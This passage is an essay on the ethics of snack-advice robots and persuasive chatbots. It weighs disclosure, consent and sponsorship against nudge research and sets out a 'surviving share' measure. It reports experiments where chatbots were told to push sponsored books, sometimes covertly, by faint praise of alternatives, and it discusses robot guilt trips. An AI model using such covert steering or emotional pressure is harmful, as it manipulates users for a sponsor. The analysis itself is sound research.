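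The second argument is convincing that there is nothing wrong with Ana being fond of her robot. It is less convincing about how the company uses that fondness, which "I was built to be liked" leaves out. A fuller statement would be "I ask about your day partly because the company hopes you will then take more of my suggestions." Ana could then decide to keep the small talk, the suggestions, both or neither. If she keeps both, her continued fondness for the robot is no objection to the arrangement. If the company doesn't give her that choice, she has learned something uncomfortable that she can do little about.

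### Children and lonely owners

The experiments with Laura, Jessie and the refrigerator robot all involved adults, so children may respond differently.

A young child may believe that the robot really is sad. For that child, "I will be sad if you take the crisps" is a false statement about someone's feelings, and an explanation during setup won't correct it. The child feels guilty even if a parent has approved the goal. Adults constantly persuade children in a similar way, for example by saying that Grandma made the soup specially, and defenders could cite this. But Grandma did make the soup, and she can stop when she sees that the child is upset. Unlike a cartoon character that promotes vegetables, the robot can react each time the child refuses, several times a day, with no adult in the room.

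An older child might realize that the robot's sadness isn't real and worry instead about whether it tells their parents what they eat. A strict rule seems right for children of any age. The robot may be cheerful about food and answer questions, but it should show no feelings about what the child takes, and it should tell the child plainly what it reports. Some children would then eat fewer vegetables than a robot that acted disappointed could have persuaded them to eat. Parents who object to this can express disappointment themselves, since theirs would be real.

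Applying the same rule to lonely adults would be a mistake if it meant removing the robot's warmth, which may be what they value most. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which AI companions relieved loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. Several people in the refrigerator study volunteered that the robot would be good company for someone living alone.

A lonely owner has more to lose by displeasing the robot. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment in which 60 people, with an average age of 69, shopped for clothes on a mock website. Those who had an animated assistant trusted the shop more, apparently because they felt socially supported. If so, people who get little support elsewhere might trust such an assistant more readily, but older people aren't necessarily lonely, and the experiment didn't compare lonely shoppers with others.

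The best protection is to make sure that the robot's companionship never depends on whether its owner follows its advice. Bickmore and colleagues' robot offered to chat whether or not people had taken its advice. A robot that learns by trial and error could easily lose this feature if longer chats on fruit evenings lead its owner to choose fruit more often. Anyone with access to the robot's log could check for this by comparing the conversations after cake with those after grapes. If the conversations after cake are shorter or cooler, the robot is penalizing its owner for choosing cake.

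## What happens when the influence is disclosed

Someone who reads a robot's log can find out how the robot has been steering its owner. If the owner finds out, she might take the grapes less often or just as often as before. Some writers would require disclosure either way. But if disclosure weakens the influence a lot, a company will resist it harder. How much the influence weakens may also help show whether people agreed with it in the first place.

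### Measuring what survives

Suppose that Ana takes the grapes on 30 of 100 evenings when the robot says nothing about snacks, and on 60 when it uses a guilt trip. The company then explains the guilt trip to her, and she takes them on 50. The robot's influence was worth 30 evenings before the explanation and 20 after it, so two-thirds of it survived. In general, the surviving share is

$$S = \frac{D - B}{U - B}$$

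Here $B$ is the baseline rate without the influence, $U$ is the rate with the influence undisclosed, and $D$ is the rate after disclosure. If $S$ is 1, disclosure made no difference, and if $S$ is 0, disclosure cancelled the influence. A negative $S$ means that people moved in the direction opposite to the influence, and an $S$ above 1 means that they complied more once they knew.

Because $S$ is an average, a value of two-thirds could mean that everybody became a little harder to influence, or that a third of the people who used to respond stopped responding. $S$ also doesn't measure whether the influence was good for anyone.

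### Sponsored books

The closest experiment to a talking robot with something to promote comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 American eBook readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books on offer "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked with a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

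| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

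To measure accuracy, the researchers asked people which books the system had favoured and counted how many of the books they named were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

The neutral chatbot is the best baseline for the surviving share, because it put the sponsored books in the same place as the persuasive one and differed only in how it talked about them:

$$S = \frac{55.5 - 26.8}{61.2 - 26.8} = \frac{28.7}{34.4} \approx 0.83$$

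About 83 percent of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning and the labels. The figure would be 85 percent with the search engine as the baseline.

The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.47 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the labels may still have had an effect. Salvi and colleagues chose group sizes large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Based on their standard errors, the share of the effect that survived labelling could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 100 percent. They ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, which makes the comparison a little weaker than one within a single round of recruitment.

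Hiding the persuasion reduced sponsored sales far more than disclosing it did. Sales of sponsored books were 20.5 points lower with the chatbot instructed to conceal its purpose than with the one that persuaded freely, because the secretive chatbot tailored its pitch to the person less often and described the other books more fully. A company that cared only about sales would therefore have chosen the labelled chatbot over the secretive one, although Bovens thought that nudges work best when people don't notice them.

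After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed the study's purpose and which books they had sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by an insignificant 1.2 points with the search engine. Since only about a third had kept the book at first, a net fall of 5 points means about one in seven of them gave it up.

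The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels. If they had already learned from these what the chatbot was doing, the debriefing should have surprised them less.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, smaller experiment in which a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people towards one of two products in an imaginary purchase. For about 36 percent of participants, the choice depended on which product the assistant promoted, and 39 percent didn't notice any steering. The steering had a weaker but still significant effect on those who did notice. People who notice steering without being told about it may differ in other ways from those who don't, so this comparison can't show how much of the effect would remain after disclosure.

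### Fruit, red crisps and a longer questionnaire

In experiments on simpler nudges, the share of the effect that survives disclosure ranges from well over 100 percent to far below zero. In *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues (2019) moved the fruit at a Dutch hospital's food counter from behind the counter to beside the till, first without a sign and later with one. In *On Nudging and Psychological Reactance*, Just and Gabrielyan gave people cans of Pringles in which every fifth crisp was red, which was meant to help them keep track of how much they ate. In *Nudging for impact*, a thesis mostly about healthy food, Van Rookhuijzen (2023) also tested whether people would fill in a longer questionnaire for no extra pay if that option was already ticked.

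| Experiment | Baseline | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit sold in a week (Cheung and colleagues) | 90 | 156 | 164 | 112% |
| Crisps eaten per person (Just and Gabrielyan) | 9.3 | 8.1 | 15.6 | −525% |
| Chose the longer questionnaire (van Rookhuijzen, second study) | 36.8% | 49.1% | 55.0% | 148% |

The fruit result is only weak evidence in favor of disclosure, because the sign just read "We help you make healthy choices". It described the motive flatteringly and didn't mention that anyone had moved the fruit, so customers learned almost nothing they could have objected to. Sales also varied a lot from week to week. In one of the four weeks between the two tests, with the fruit back behind the counter, the shop still sold 140 pieces.

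Floor Kroese, David Marchiori and Denise de Ridder ran a similar field experiment at a train station in 2016. According to Michaelsen, they too changed where healthy food was placed and found that disclosing this made no difference.

In the crisps study, disclosure backfired. People watched a 20-minute sitcom with a can of crisps beside them. Those who knew only that some crisps were red ate about as much as those with ordinary cans. Those who were also told that red crisps had been shown to make people eat less ate 15.6 crisps on average, two-thirds more than people with ordinary cans.

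A surviving share of −525 percent shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The undisclosed nudge reduced eating by only 1.2 crisps, which could easily be chance. The surviving share is meaningful only when the undisclosed influence clearly works. The increase in eating after the explanation was statistically significant, but the researchers assigned whole sessions, not individuals, to each version, so one unusually hungry audience could have affected the result.

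Just and Gabrielyan attribute the increase to reactance. In the theory psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people who feel that someone is threatening one of their freedoms try to restore it, often by doing what that person discourages. A viewer who hears that the red crisps are there to make them eat less may therefore eat more to show that nobody controls them.

Reactance doesn't fit all of the results. Another 71 people heard the explanation and then chose between a can with red crisps and an ordinary one. Those who chose the red crisps ate 13.6 on average. Those who asked for an ordinary can and got one still ate 12.3, although nobody had interfered with their choice. As a group, these 71 people ate significantly more than those who had never heard the explanation. Just and Gabrielyan accept that people may have overcompensated for the nudge while trying to eat their usual amount.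 The talk about eating less may also have made people think about eating.

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, provide better evidence of reactance, though only from imaginary choices. They asked students about a savings plan that would take 8 percent of their salary unless they cancelled it. When students could decide whether to join, 74 percent in Germany, 79 percent in Israel and 78 percent in the United States said they would. When the government had enrolled them automatically and they could opt out, 42 to 55 percent in Germany, 68 to 70 percent in Israel and 60 to 65 percent in the United States said they would stay in. The fall is striking because automatic enrolment usually raises participation.

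All of these students knew how the plan worked, so they were reacting to the government's involvement rather than to a disclosure. Students in Israel and the United States objected less to a healthy-eating nudge when it came from an employer. An owner who has asked a robot for help has even less reason to feel that someone is taking away her freedom. Her teenage son, who never asked, could well react like the people with the red crisps.

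### Disclosed defaults

Most of the other evidence concerns defaults. In van Rookhuijzen's experiment, people who were told about the preselected answer kept it more often than people who weren't. The unusually frank message pointed out the preselected option, explained that it was there to encourage people to choose the longer questionnaire, and said that people are "usually unaware of its influence". The effect lasted until the next day, when nothing was preselected. That day, 33.5 percent of the control group chose the longer version, compared with 40.5 percent of those who had seen the undisclosed default and 47.8 percent of those who had seen the disclosed one.

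Van Rookhuijzen suggests that some people may have read the message as a further request from the researchers, who were paying them and would benefit from the extra answers. Much of this research has a similar problem, because in most of these experiments the researcher is also the one doing the nudging. Michaelsen quotes a disclosure from another study that was far from neutral, since it told participants they would "guarantee" that the researchers met their objectives if they complied.

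In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested a more serious choice by asking people to imagine making decisions about end-of-life medical treatment, with one option already selected. Telling people about the default didn't change its effect. The researchers then told everyone about the default and had them choose again with nothing selected, and the original default still influenced their answers. As van Rookhuijzen notes, the study had no group that chose without a default from the start, so it can't show what share of the default's effect remained.

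In a 2018 experiment with real money, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues set a default donation of €8 from the €10 that participants had earned for taking part. Disclosing the default changed neither how much people gave nor how much pressure they felt, according to Michaelsen. In another donation experiment, disclosure did reduce the nudge's effect, and the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent.

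The latest meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), combines 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. It found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This result is fragile. The advantage disappeared among studies that included a group without any nudge. Two methods of correcting for unpublished results reduced it to about zero, while another raised it to 0.40. About 88 percent of the results concerned defaults. Only two concerned food, both from the Dutch hospital, and together they showed practically no difference (0.02).

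The figure of 0.12 compares $D$ with $U$ and leaves out $B$, so it can't give a surviving share by itself. A surviving share needs all its numbers from the same experiment, so an average nudge effect from another meta-analysis can't replace the missing comparison with $B$. One such meta-analysis put the average at 0.43 standard deviations, and using it would give (0.43 + 0.12) / 0.43, or 128 percent. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the 0.43 averages hundreds of studies of different nudges on different people, so it doesn't give the effect of any particular nudge.

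Together, these studies give no reason to expect that disclosing a nudge will usually eliminate its effect. They are much less informative about a robot that talks, because it can change its arguments from one evening to the next, which makes its influence harder to describe fully than a pre-ticked box. Michaelsen raises the common concern that participants had too little at stake to care about the influence, but this matters less for snack choices, where most people also have little at stake.

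### Agreement or incomprehension?

When an influence still works after it is disclosed, people may have understood it and been content to go along with it. Alternatively, the disclosure may not have explained how the influence worked, so people had no new reason to object.

Some results suggest that people keep following a disclosed nudge when they agree with it. Michaelsen describes an experiment by Mary Steffel and colleagues in which people imagined choosing the features of a new apartment, some of which were already selected. Disclosing this reduced the number of luxury features they took but not the number of environmentally friendly ones. In another experiment, a message about other people's choices encouraged participants to pick a risky lottery, but it worked less well after disclosure. People in these studies seem to have used the disclosure to reject influences they had no reason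 of their own to follow. So if the robot's owner really wants to eat more fruit, her behaviour might change little when she learns how the robot encourages her.

For the sponsored books, a lack of understanding is the better explanation. Even with the labels on screen, people reached just over a third of the possible accuracy, and the debriefing reduced sales by as much as it did in the groups without labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but did not connect this to the chatbot's arguments.

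The chatbot's methods help explain why. It praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the best predictor of a sale was whether it raised doubts about the other books or gave them short, flat descriptions. The researchers didn't control when it used these tactics, so they can't be sure that the tactics caused the sales. Still, a "Sponsored" label on one novel is no warning that the lukewarm description of the next is part of the same sales effort. A robot that listed the good points of grapes and then mentioned that the crisps "are also there" would be using much the same tactic.

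Most of those who kept their book did so even after the full debriefing, which the researchers see as a sign of genuine conviction. But they were comparing the book with a dollar, not with the book they would have picked without the sales talk. They may have liked the book and still objected to how the chatbot sold it. Arad and Rubinstein found a similar split over food. Almost all their students agreed that people should eat less unhealthy food, but between 31 and 45 percent, depending on the country, disliked the idea of the government requiring cafeterias to play background music that makes people eat better. A majority preferred green labels on healthy food even if the labels worked less well. The publicity test covers both method and motive, so a nudge doesn't pass just because people approve of its goal.

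Disclosure may also have made no difference in some experiments on defaults because it barely changed what participants understood. In several experiments, about half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In others, the nudge was obvious without disclosure. For example, 71 percent of one sample of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out.

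Surviving shares above 100 percent need a further explanation, because neither agreeing nor failing to understand would make people comply more than before. Michaelsen calls a disclosed nudge a possible "double nudge", since the disclosure message can also push people. In one experiment, the message alone raised compliance more than the default did. People may also understand and dislike an influence but still be unable to resist it, which could be what happened when Loewenstein's participants chose again.

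### What a disclosure has to explain

Researchers can't tell whether people agree with the influence or just didn't understand the disclosure unless it says something people could disagree with. Michaelsen proposes that people should at least learn that someone is trying to influence them, and towards what. The warning and labels on the books came close to this standard, yet most people still couldn't identify the promotion correctly. In a conversation, the disclosure should also describe the method, including how the speaker treats the options it isn't recommending.

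A company could tell the owner of a snack robot:

> The robot names the grapes first and tells you more about them than about the crisps, because people often choose what they have heard most about. It does this because you asked to eat fewer crisps. Nobody pays us to promote grapes. You can turn this off and keep the evening chat.

Without the words "than about the crisps", the message would have the same gap as the "Sponsored" label. It also shouldn't thank the owner in advance or remind her how much healthier she will be, since that would turn it into another nudge. If the robot picks its lines by learning what works on her, she needs to hear this too, with an example of a line it has used on her.

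Researchers would then have to check that she understood. They could ask her to pick out, from several descriptions, what the robot does to steer her toward the grapes. They should ask the same question of people who never received the explanation, partly because some will have worked it out for themselves. If researchers excluded only the people who received the explanation and failed the question, the two groups would contain different kinds of people, and comparing them would no longer be fair.

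### An experiment with a snack robot

The experiment would put robots in the homes of people who want to eat fewer crisps. The robots would stay for at least two months so that owners could get used to them. The researchers would randomly assign households to three groups. One group would hear nothing about the steering, another would get a label such as "This robot encourages healthy choices", and the third would get the full explanation.

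In every home, the robot would steer on a random half of the evenings and only chat on the others. This makes it possible to separate the influence from the push that the explanation itself might give. If $E$ is how often people take the grapes after hearing the explanation but without steering that evening, the surviving share becomes

$$S^* = \frac{D - E}{U - B}$$

In an invented example, steering raises the rate from 30 to 60 percent among people who have heard nothing. Among those given the full explanation, the rate is 40 percent without steering and 58 percent with it. The simple formula gives (58 − 30)/30, or 93 percent, which suggests that the explanation hardly mattered. The corrected formula gives (58 − 40)/30, or 60 percent. The explanation reduced the effect of steering from 30 points to 18, but it also reminded people of their goal, which raised the rate without steering by 10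 points. The simple formula mixes these two effects.

The default in Van Rookhuijzen's study still had an effect the next day, so the robot's steering might also influence snack choices on evenings when it doesn't steer. Comparing those evenings with evenings in a few households where the robot never steers would show how large this carryover is.

The researchers could also have some robots promote a snack that they had picked at random, as Salvi and colleagues did with the books, and include this fact in the full explanation. The possible explanations for a surviving effect then predict different results:

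| If owners... | Steering towards their own goal | Steering towards a random snack |
|---|---|---|
| agree with the steering when it serves their goal | survives the full explanation | fades after the full explanation |
| would object if they understood the method | survives the label, fades after the full explanation | survives the label, fades after the full explanation |
| understand and object, but can't resist | survives the full explanation | survives the full explanation |

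Steering towards an owner's own goal could still work after the full explanation, either because she agrees with it or because she can't resist it. To distinguish these reasons, the researchers could give everyone the full explanation at the end and let them turn the steering off without losing the robot's company. They should offer this choice on a private form, so that nobody keeps the steering on to please the robot or the researchers. If an owner understands the method and can easily stop it but leaves it on, that is much better evidence that she agrees than if she just keeps eating grapes.

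The study would need about 1,500 people in each group, each making one choice, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 55 percent, which is close to the fall that Salvi and colleagues observed. Recording many evenings in each home would reduce this number, but not in proportion to the number of evenings, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

The group that isn't told about the influence would also have some warning. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, and a study that puts cameras and microphones in people's kitchens would need at least as much consent. Some of these owners would probably guess that the robot was trying to influence them. If that made them more resistant, the undisclosed influence would look weaker than it is in an ordinary home, and the share that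 survives disclosure would come out too high.

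## Whose goals the robot serves

A company that sells robots to everybody can't assume that its customers want to eat fewer crisps, as researchers can when they recruit only people who do. Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but Ana may judge differently at breakfast and at ten at night, or before she buys the robot and a year later. Somebody else may also have chosen the goal for her. The company has to justify the same remark by the robot differently in each case.

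### Before the nudge or after it

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, sorts nudges by what people wanted beforehand. In the easy cases, people know what they want and the nudge helps them get it. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor texts him. Other people have trouble with self-control and know it. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and frightening pictures on the cigarette packet make him quit. He wanted to quit beforehand and is glad afterwards, so his view of quitting is the same whenever he is asked.

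In the hard cases, what people want depends on the nudge. If Mary starts out in a cheap health plan with limited cover, she likes it and stays. If she had started out in an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have liked that one too. Gretchen used to eat high-calorie lunches at work, until her employer made salad and fruit the easiest things to see and reach. Now she eats those and enjoys them. The new layout didn't correct a mistake, because she knew her old lunches were high in calories and enjoyed them too.

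Sunstein replies that the standard still rules some things out. If Gretchen disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed. When several nudges would each leave people content, he thinks the choice architect must examine people's welfare directly or look at what informed people pick when they choose actively. He admits that it may not be comforting to approve of a nudge because it changed what people like, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero loves Big Brother.

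A robot that speaks every evening has many more chances than a salad bar to change someone's taste. Suppose Ana likes crisps and has no wish to eat fewer, but after six months of the robot's friendly remarks about grapes, she prefers grapes. If only her later judgement counts, the robot has made her better off. By that standard, a robot that spent six months talking a grape lover into preferring crisps would also have made that person better off, so the standard favours whoever persuades most thoroughly.

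Relying only on people's judgments from before the nudge has a different fault. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, enjoyed phoning friends while driving until vivid warnings convinced him it was dangerous. It would be odd to object to the warnings because he hadn't asked anyone to change his mind.

Unlike Jonathan, who can explain what he learned about driving, Ana may have learned nothing about grapes. The company could therefore look beyond her contentment by telling her how the robot had influenced her taste, switching off its remarks for a month, and seeing whether she still preferred grapes and was glad her taste had changed. This test wouldn't be conclusive, since she might keep eating grapes out of habit, but it would be much better than asking her while the robot is still praising them.

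### Ana at breakfast and Ana at ten o'clock

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people always have a settled preference to discover. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that this description treats a person as a rational agent with stable preferences inside a psychological shell that makes errors. On this view, the choice architect's job is to remove the errors and discover what the inner agent prefers.

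Sugden argues that this picture has no adequate basis in psychology. Its supporters give no independent way to tell which influences on a choice are errors. They also give no reason to think choices would be consistent once the errors were gone. Someone who made no errors might still take a different lunch when the cafeteria changed its display. If so, removing all of Ana's mistakes wouldn't reveal whether she really prefers grapes or crisps.

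He also thinks that Thaler and Sunstein argue about diet in the wrong order. They start from the health risks and infer that overweight people must have made a mistake, rather than first identifying a mistake and then concluding that these people's diet is bad for them by their own standards.

Sunstein grants that a busy person with no bias might grab the first thing she sees, but he thinks it is often reasonable to assume that people already have preferences and fail to satisfy them because they lack information or have a bias. Sugden replied in 2018 that the main problem is context, not time. In one of Sunstein's examples, a patient named Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and he would have been just as happy to refuse if the doctor had stressed the opposite. Sugden points out that Thomas might look at a medical website shortly before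 the operation, see the risks described more vividly, and wish he had refused, so his judgement after the nudge isn't final either.

Hunger is part of the context when people choose snacks. Calm people often underestimate how tempted they will be, a tendency the economist George Loewenstein called the hot–cold empathy gap. This seems to favour letting Ana decide at breakfast. Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from dinner guests who were ruining their appetites, and they thanked him immediately. Sugden agrees that those guests wanted the nudge.

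But people don't always favour restraint when they are calm. Sugden imagines Jane, who is seriously overweight, knows what dieticians recommend and usually chooses cake anyway. Filling in a questionnaire with no cake in sight, she might explain that she breaks her resolutions when she is in the mood and doesn't believe in being obsessive about them. A dietician could call this an excuse, but it is still Jane's own calm judgement, so nobody can claim that eating cake goes against what she thinks matters.

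It isn't clear how common Janes are. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, 70 percent agreed that they did. Sugden objected that this set a very low bar, and that the question opened by mentioning that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. His example is a betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, where about 3,000 a week used a "panic button" to lock themselves out of their accounts. That is roughly one customer in 900 each week, though many of the others may have had no self-control problem.

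Requests for help would be a suitable test of whether a snack robot's owner wants to be steered. Sugden accepts "as judged by themselves" as a coherent standard for people who acknowledge a problem with self-control, so his objection is weak against a robot whose owner asked it for help and much stronger against one that arrives with healthy eating already switched on. Hausman would justify nudges by rules of prudence that hold for most people, without appealing to inner preferences. On this view, a cafeteria may display healthy food prominently even though nobody can know whether this benefits a particular diner. That policy is reasonable for a cafeteria, but a robot can ask its owner, so the company has little excuse for guessing.

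### People who cared less complied more

In the refrigerator study, people who had rated a healthy diet as less important to them tended to comply more (r = −0.48). Bickmore and colleagues suggest that the robot may have most influenced people with little motivation of their own to eat well. A health official would find this encouraging, since information alone may do little for such people.

If the result is real, the robot was most effective with people who care little about healthy eating. This is awkward for the standard that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", because healthy eating is less of a goal for these people. The defence that the robot helps people do what they already want is therefore weakest for them.

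A more innocent interpretation is that people who don't care much about their diet may be indifferent between yogurt and a chocolate bar and happy to let something else decide, so following the advice doesn't make them worse off. But then, like Mary with her health plans, they are content either way, and whoever chooses the recommendation decides what they eat. They would also be the easiest people for a sponsor to steer.

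The finding is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The calculation seems to include the eight people who never heard a recommendation. Among the other 13, the same correlation would have a p-value of about .10, and its plausible values would range from −0.82, which is very strong, to 0.10, which is slightly positive. The analysis was also exploratory, and researchers who look at several relationships will sometimes find one by chance.

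Even the description "cared less" needs caution. The average rating was 8.4 out of 10, so some of these people may have answered 7 when others answered 9. Those who cared most may also have passed over the recommended snack because they already had healthy favourites. A better study would ask people beforehand what they wanted to eat more or less of, then check whether the robot moved them towards or away from those goals.

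### "Have the grapes", for four different reasons

Ana has a partner, Paul. Suppose the robot says "Have the grapes" to her at the same hour and in the same voice, no matter who set its goal.

| Who set the goal | What the company would have to tell Ana | Does it pass the publicity test? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | "You asked for help eating fewer crisps." | Yes |
| Paul | "Paul asked us to get you to eat fewer crisps." | Only if Ana has given Paul a say in this. If Paul wants it kept from her, no. |
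| Her health insurer | "Your insurer expects to pay less if you eat fewer crisps." | Perhaps, if she knew this when she accepted the robot and can switch off the advice. |
| A fruit company | "A grower pays us each time you take its grapes." | No, if she thinks the robot is choosing for her benefit. |

Thaler and Sunstein let the person being steered judge what makes them better off, so it isn't enough for Paul to know Ana well and be right about the crisps. If she once told him to do whatever it took, he can justify the limit by reminding her of that when she finds out, but if he set it because her weight bothers him, he would probably prefer that the robot not mention it.

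Advice that passes the publicity test is usually libertarian paternalism too, but the insurer's advice could pass without being so, because its purpose would be to save the insurer money. Sugden notes that people also defend healthy-eating nudges by pointing to the costs that poor health imposes on others. An insurer could openly use that argument, and Ana might accept it in return for a free robot. If her premium rose every time she took the crisps, the advice would no longer be a nudge.

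The fruit company's payment is harder to judge when Ana's own goal would have led the robot to recommend grapes anyway. The payment changes nothing she hears or eats that evening, but it matters on other evenings. If Ana decides that she is eating too much sugar and wants nuts instead, a robot that serves her goal will stop recommending grapes, while one that serves the grower will keep recommending them until the contract ends. The company can defend the remark to her only if the robot would change its advice when she changed her mind.

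The manufacturer has a commercial motive even when it charges a monthly subscription, but it earns the same amount whichever snack Ana takes. A payment for each bunch of grapes gives it a stake in her choice. The manufacturer could remove this conflict of interest by refusing such payments for anything the robot recommends.

Bickmore and colleagues don't mention paid recommendations in their account of products already on sale. They describe Samsung's Bespoke AI Hybrid refrigerator, which tracks the food inside and recommends recipes, and whose assistant, Bixby, waits for commands. The omission doesn't show that home assistants in general are free of sponsors. A recipe could include a paid mention of a yogurt brand as easily as a spoken remark could, and the sponsored book experiment showed how well a chatbot can sell what it is told to promote.

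### Choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) defines a "choice engine" as a tool, usually online, that takes some information about people and their preferences and returns recommendations. He told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, asked which breed to get, and thought the answer was excellent. A robot that asks Ana about her goals and then suggests grapes is also a choice engine.

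His argument for choice engines begins with the failures of nudges that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Those who need help may keep eating as before and feel sad and ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A choice engine could help the people who want help and leave the others alone. It could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate pleasures and burdens.

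A dishonest designer could use the same knowledge. Sunstein writes that some choice engines for retirement savings might be "fiendish", meaning that they help the plan provider instead of the workers. A robot that can identify people with little interest in their diet could offer them extra help or sell them the most profitable food. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) warns that self-interested actors might use choice engines to exploit people's biases and lack of information, and adds that illiberal AI already exists. He wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) trace the benefits and harms of algorithms largely to personalisation, and consider unsophisticated consumers especially vulnerable.

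Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of Sunstein's argument, claims that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work as promised. In the kitchen, Ana might get a sensible suggestion every night and gradually stop forming opinions about snacks. Nobody would have deceived her, but her judgement would no longer be much of a check on the robot. The loss seems small if it is limited to snacks, since plenty of people would happily never think about them again. It would be more serious if the same assistant also chose her news, her pension and her friends.

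### What Ana agreed to at setup

Reijula and Hertwig argue that self-nudging avoids the usual worries about autonomy because no outside party changes the setting for the choice. This is true when Ana moves her biscuits to the back of the cupboard. If she uses a robot, she still picks the goal, but a company writes the robot's lines or the rule that selects them, so an outside party is again changing the setting for her choice.

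They also think self-nudgers need to understand why a technique works. They propose a short fact sheet that describes the problem, the technique, the psychology behind it, how to use it, and any known benefits and side effects. An owner who ticks a box marked "Help me snack less" has consented to a goal and trusted somebody else with the method, but she has learned almost none of this information.

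There is still a good argument for having the robot follow what its user decided at setup, even on an evening when the user is hungry. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Reijula and Hertwig quote, considered how to eat only a few salted peanuts while talking for an hour beside a bowl of them. His rule was not to eat the first one, since stopping at zero is easier than stopping at five. He recommended making such rules when there are no peanuts around and one isn't hungry. Odysseus went further and had his crew tie him to the mast and keep him there whatever he said while the Sirens sang.

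Ana is in much less danger than Odysseus. Reijula and Hertwig concede that self-control can go too far, as it does in misers and people with anorexia, and that no self-nudge is neutral between a person's competing desires. So the goal Ana set in March shouldn't automatically override what she wants when she opens the refrigerator in October. A workable compromise would be for the robot to let her silence its advice at once for the evening, then ask her at breakfast whether to keep, change or drop the goal.

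Her consent also has to cover what the robot later says. Suppose she agreed to "personal reminders" and heard one example, "You wanted to eat fewer crisps." Later the robot mentions her father's diabetes, which she once talked about in an evening chat, because it has learned that the subject makes her hesitate. The remark is true and is a personal reminder, but she can't have pictured it when she agreed. The company should ask her again before the robot uses a new kind of appeal or a new kind of information. It should also ask again if the sponsor changes, even if the robot's lines stay the same, because the motive she accepted has changed.

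One person's consent is an even weaker justification for steering others who use the same refrigerator. Reijula and Hertwig observe that people can impose strict limits on themselves without restricting anybody else's liberty. But in a shared kitchen, one person's limits often restrict others too. If Ana hides the biscuits from herself, she also hides them from Paul, and a robot that speaks to whoever opens the door will also speak to their guests.

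A guest who hears "Have the grapes" once has little to complain about, since a host might say the same. The guest has more reason to complain if the robot tries to make them feel guilty or records what they took. The simplest rule is for the robot to say nothing about food unless it recognises someone who has asked for advice. It would then need to store only Ana's face or voice. Guests who wanted a suggestion could ask for one.

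### What public approval can show

A manufacturer might hope to answer these questions with a survey. Sunstein (2016), in *Do People Like Nudges?*, asked a nationally representative sample of 563 Americans about 34 nudges and found that people judged them mostly by their aims. In the clearest example, 58 percent approved of automatically giving a wife her husband's surname unless she opted out, while 24 percent approved of the same kind of default when it gave a husband his wife's surname.

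Several of the other nudges concerned food:

| Nudge | Approved |
|---|---|
| Calorie labels at chain restaurants | 87% |
| "Traffic light" labels that rank food by health | 64% |
| An emotional campaign in which obese adults talk about their regrets | 57% |
| Making grocery stores put their healthiest food in prominent places | 56% |
| Making cinemas run subliminal advertisements against smoking and overeating | 41% |

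Sunstein wrote the emotional campaign to be arguably manipulative and expected people to reject it. Support did fall when people suspected the nudger's motives or thought a nudge went against the interests or values of most of the people it affected.

For the publicity test, such results are fairly good evidence about whether an aim is defensible but poor evidence about a method. Two in five Americans accepted subliminal advertising for a healthy purpose, although Thaler and Sunstein reject it because viewers can't detect the messages. If a manufacturer asked people whether they would like a robot to help families eat well, many would probably say yes, but their answers wouldn't show what they think of guilt trips. The question would have to include what the robot says, why it works and who is paying.

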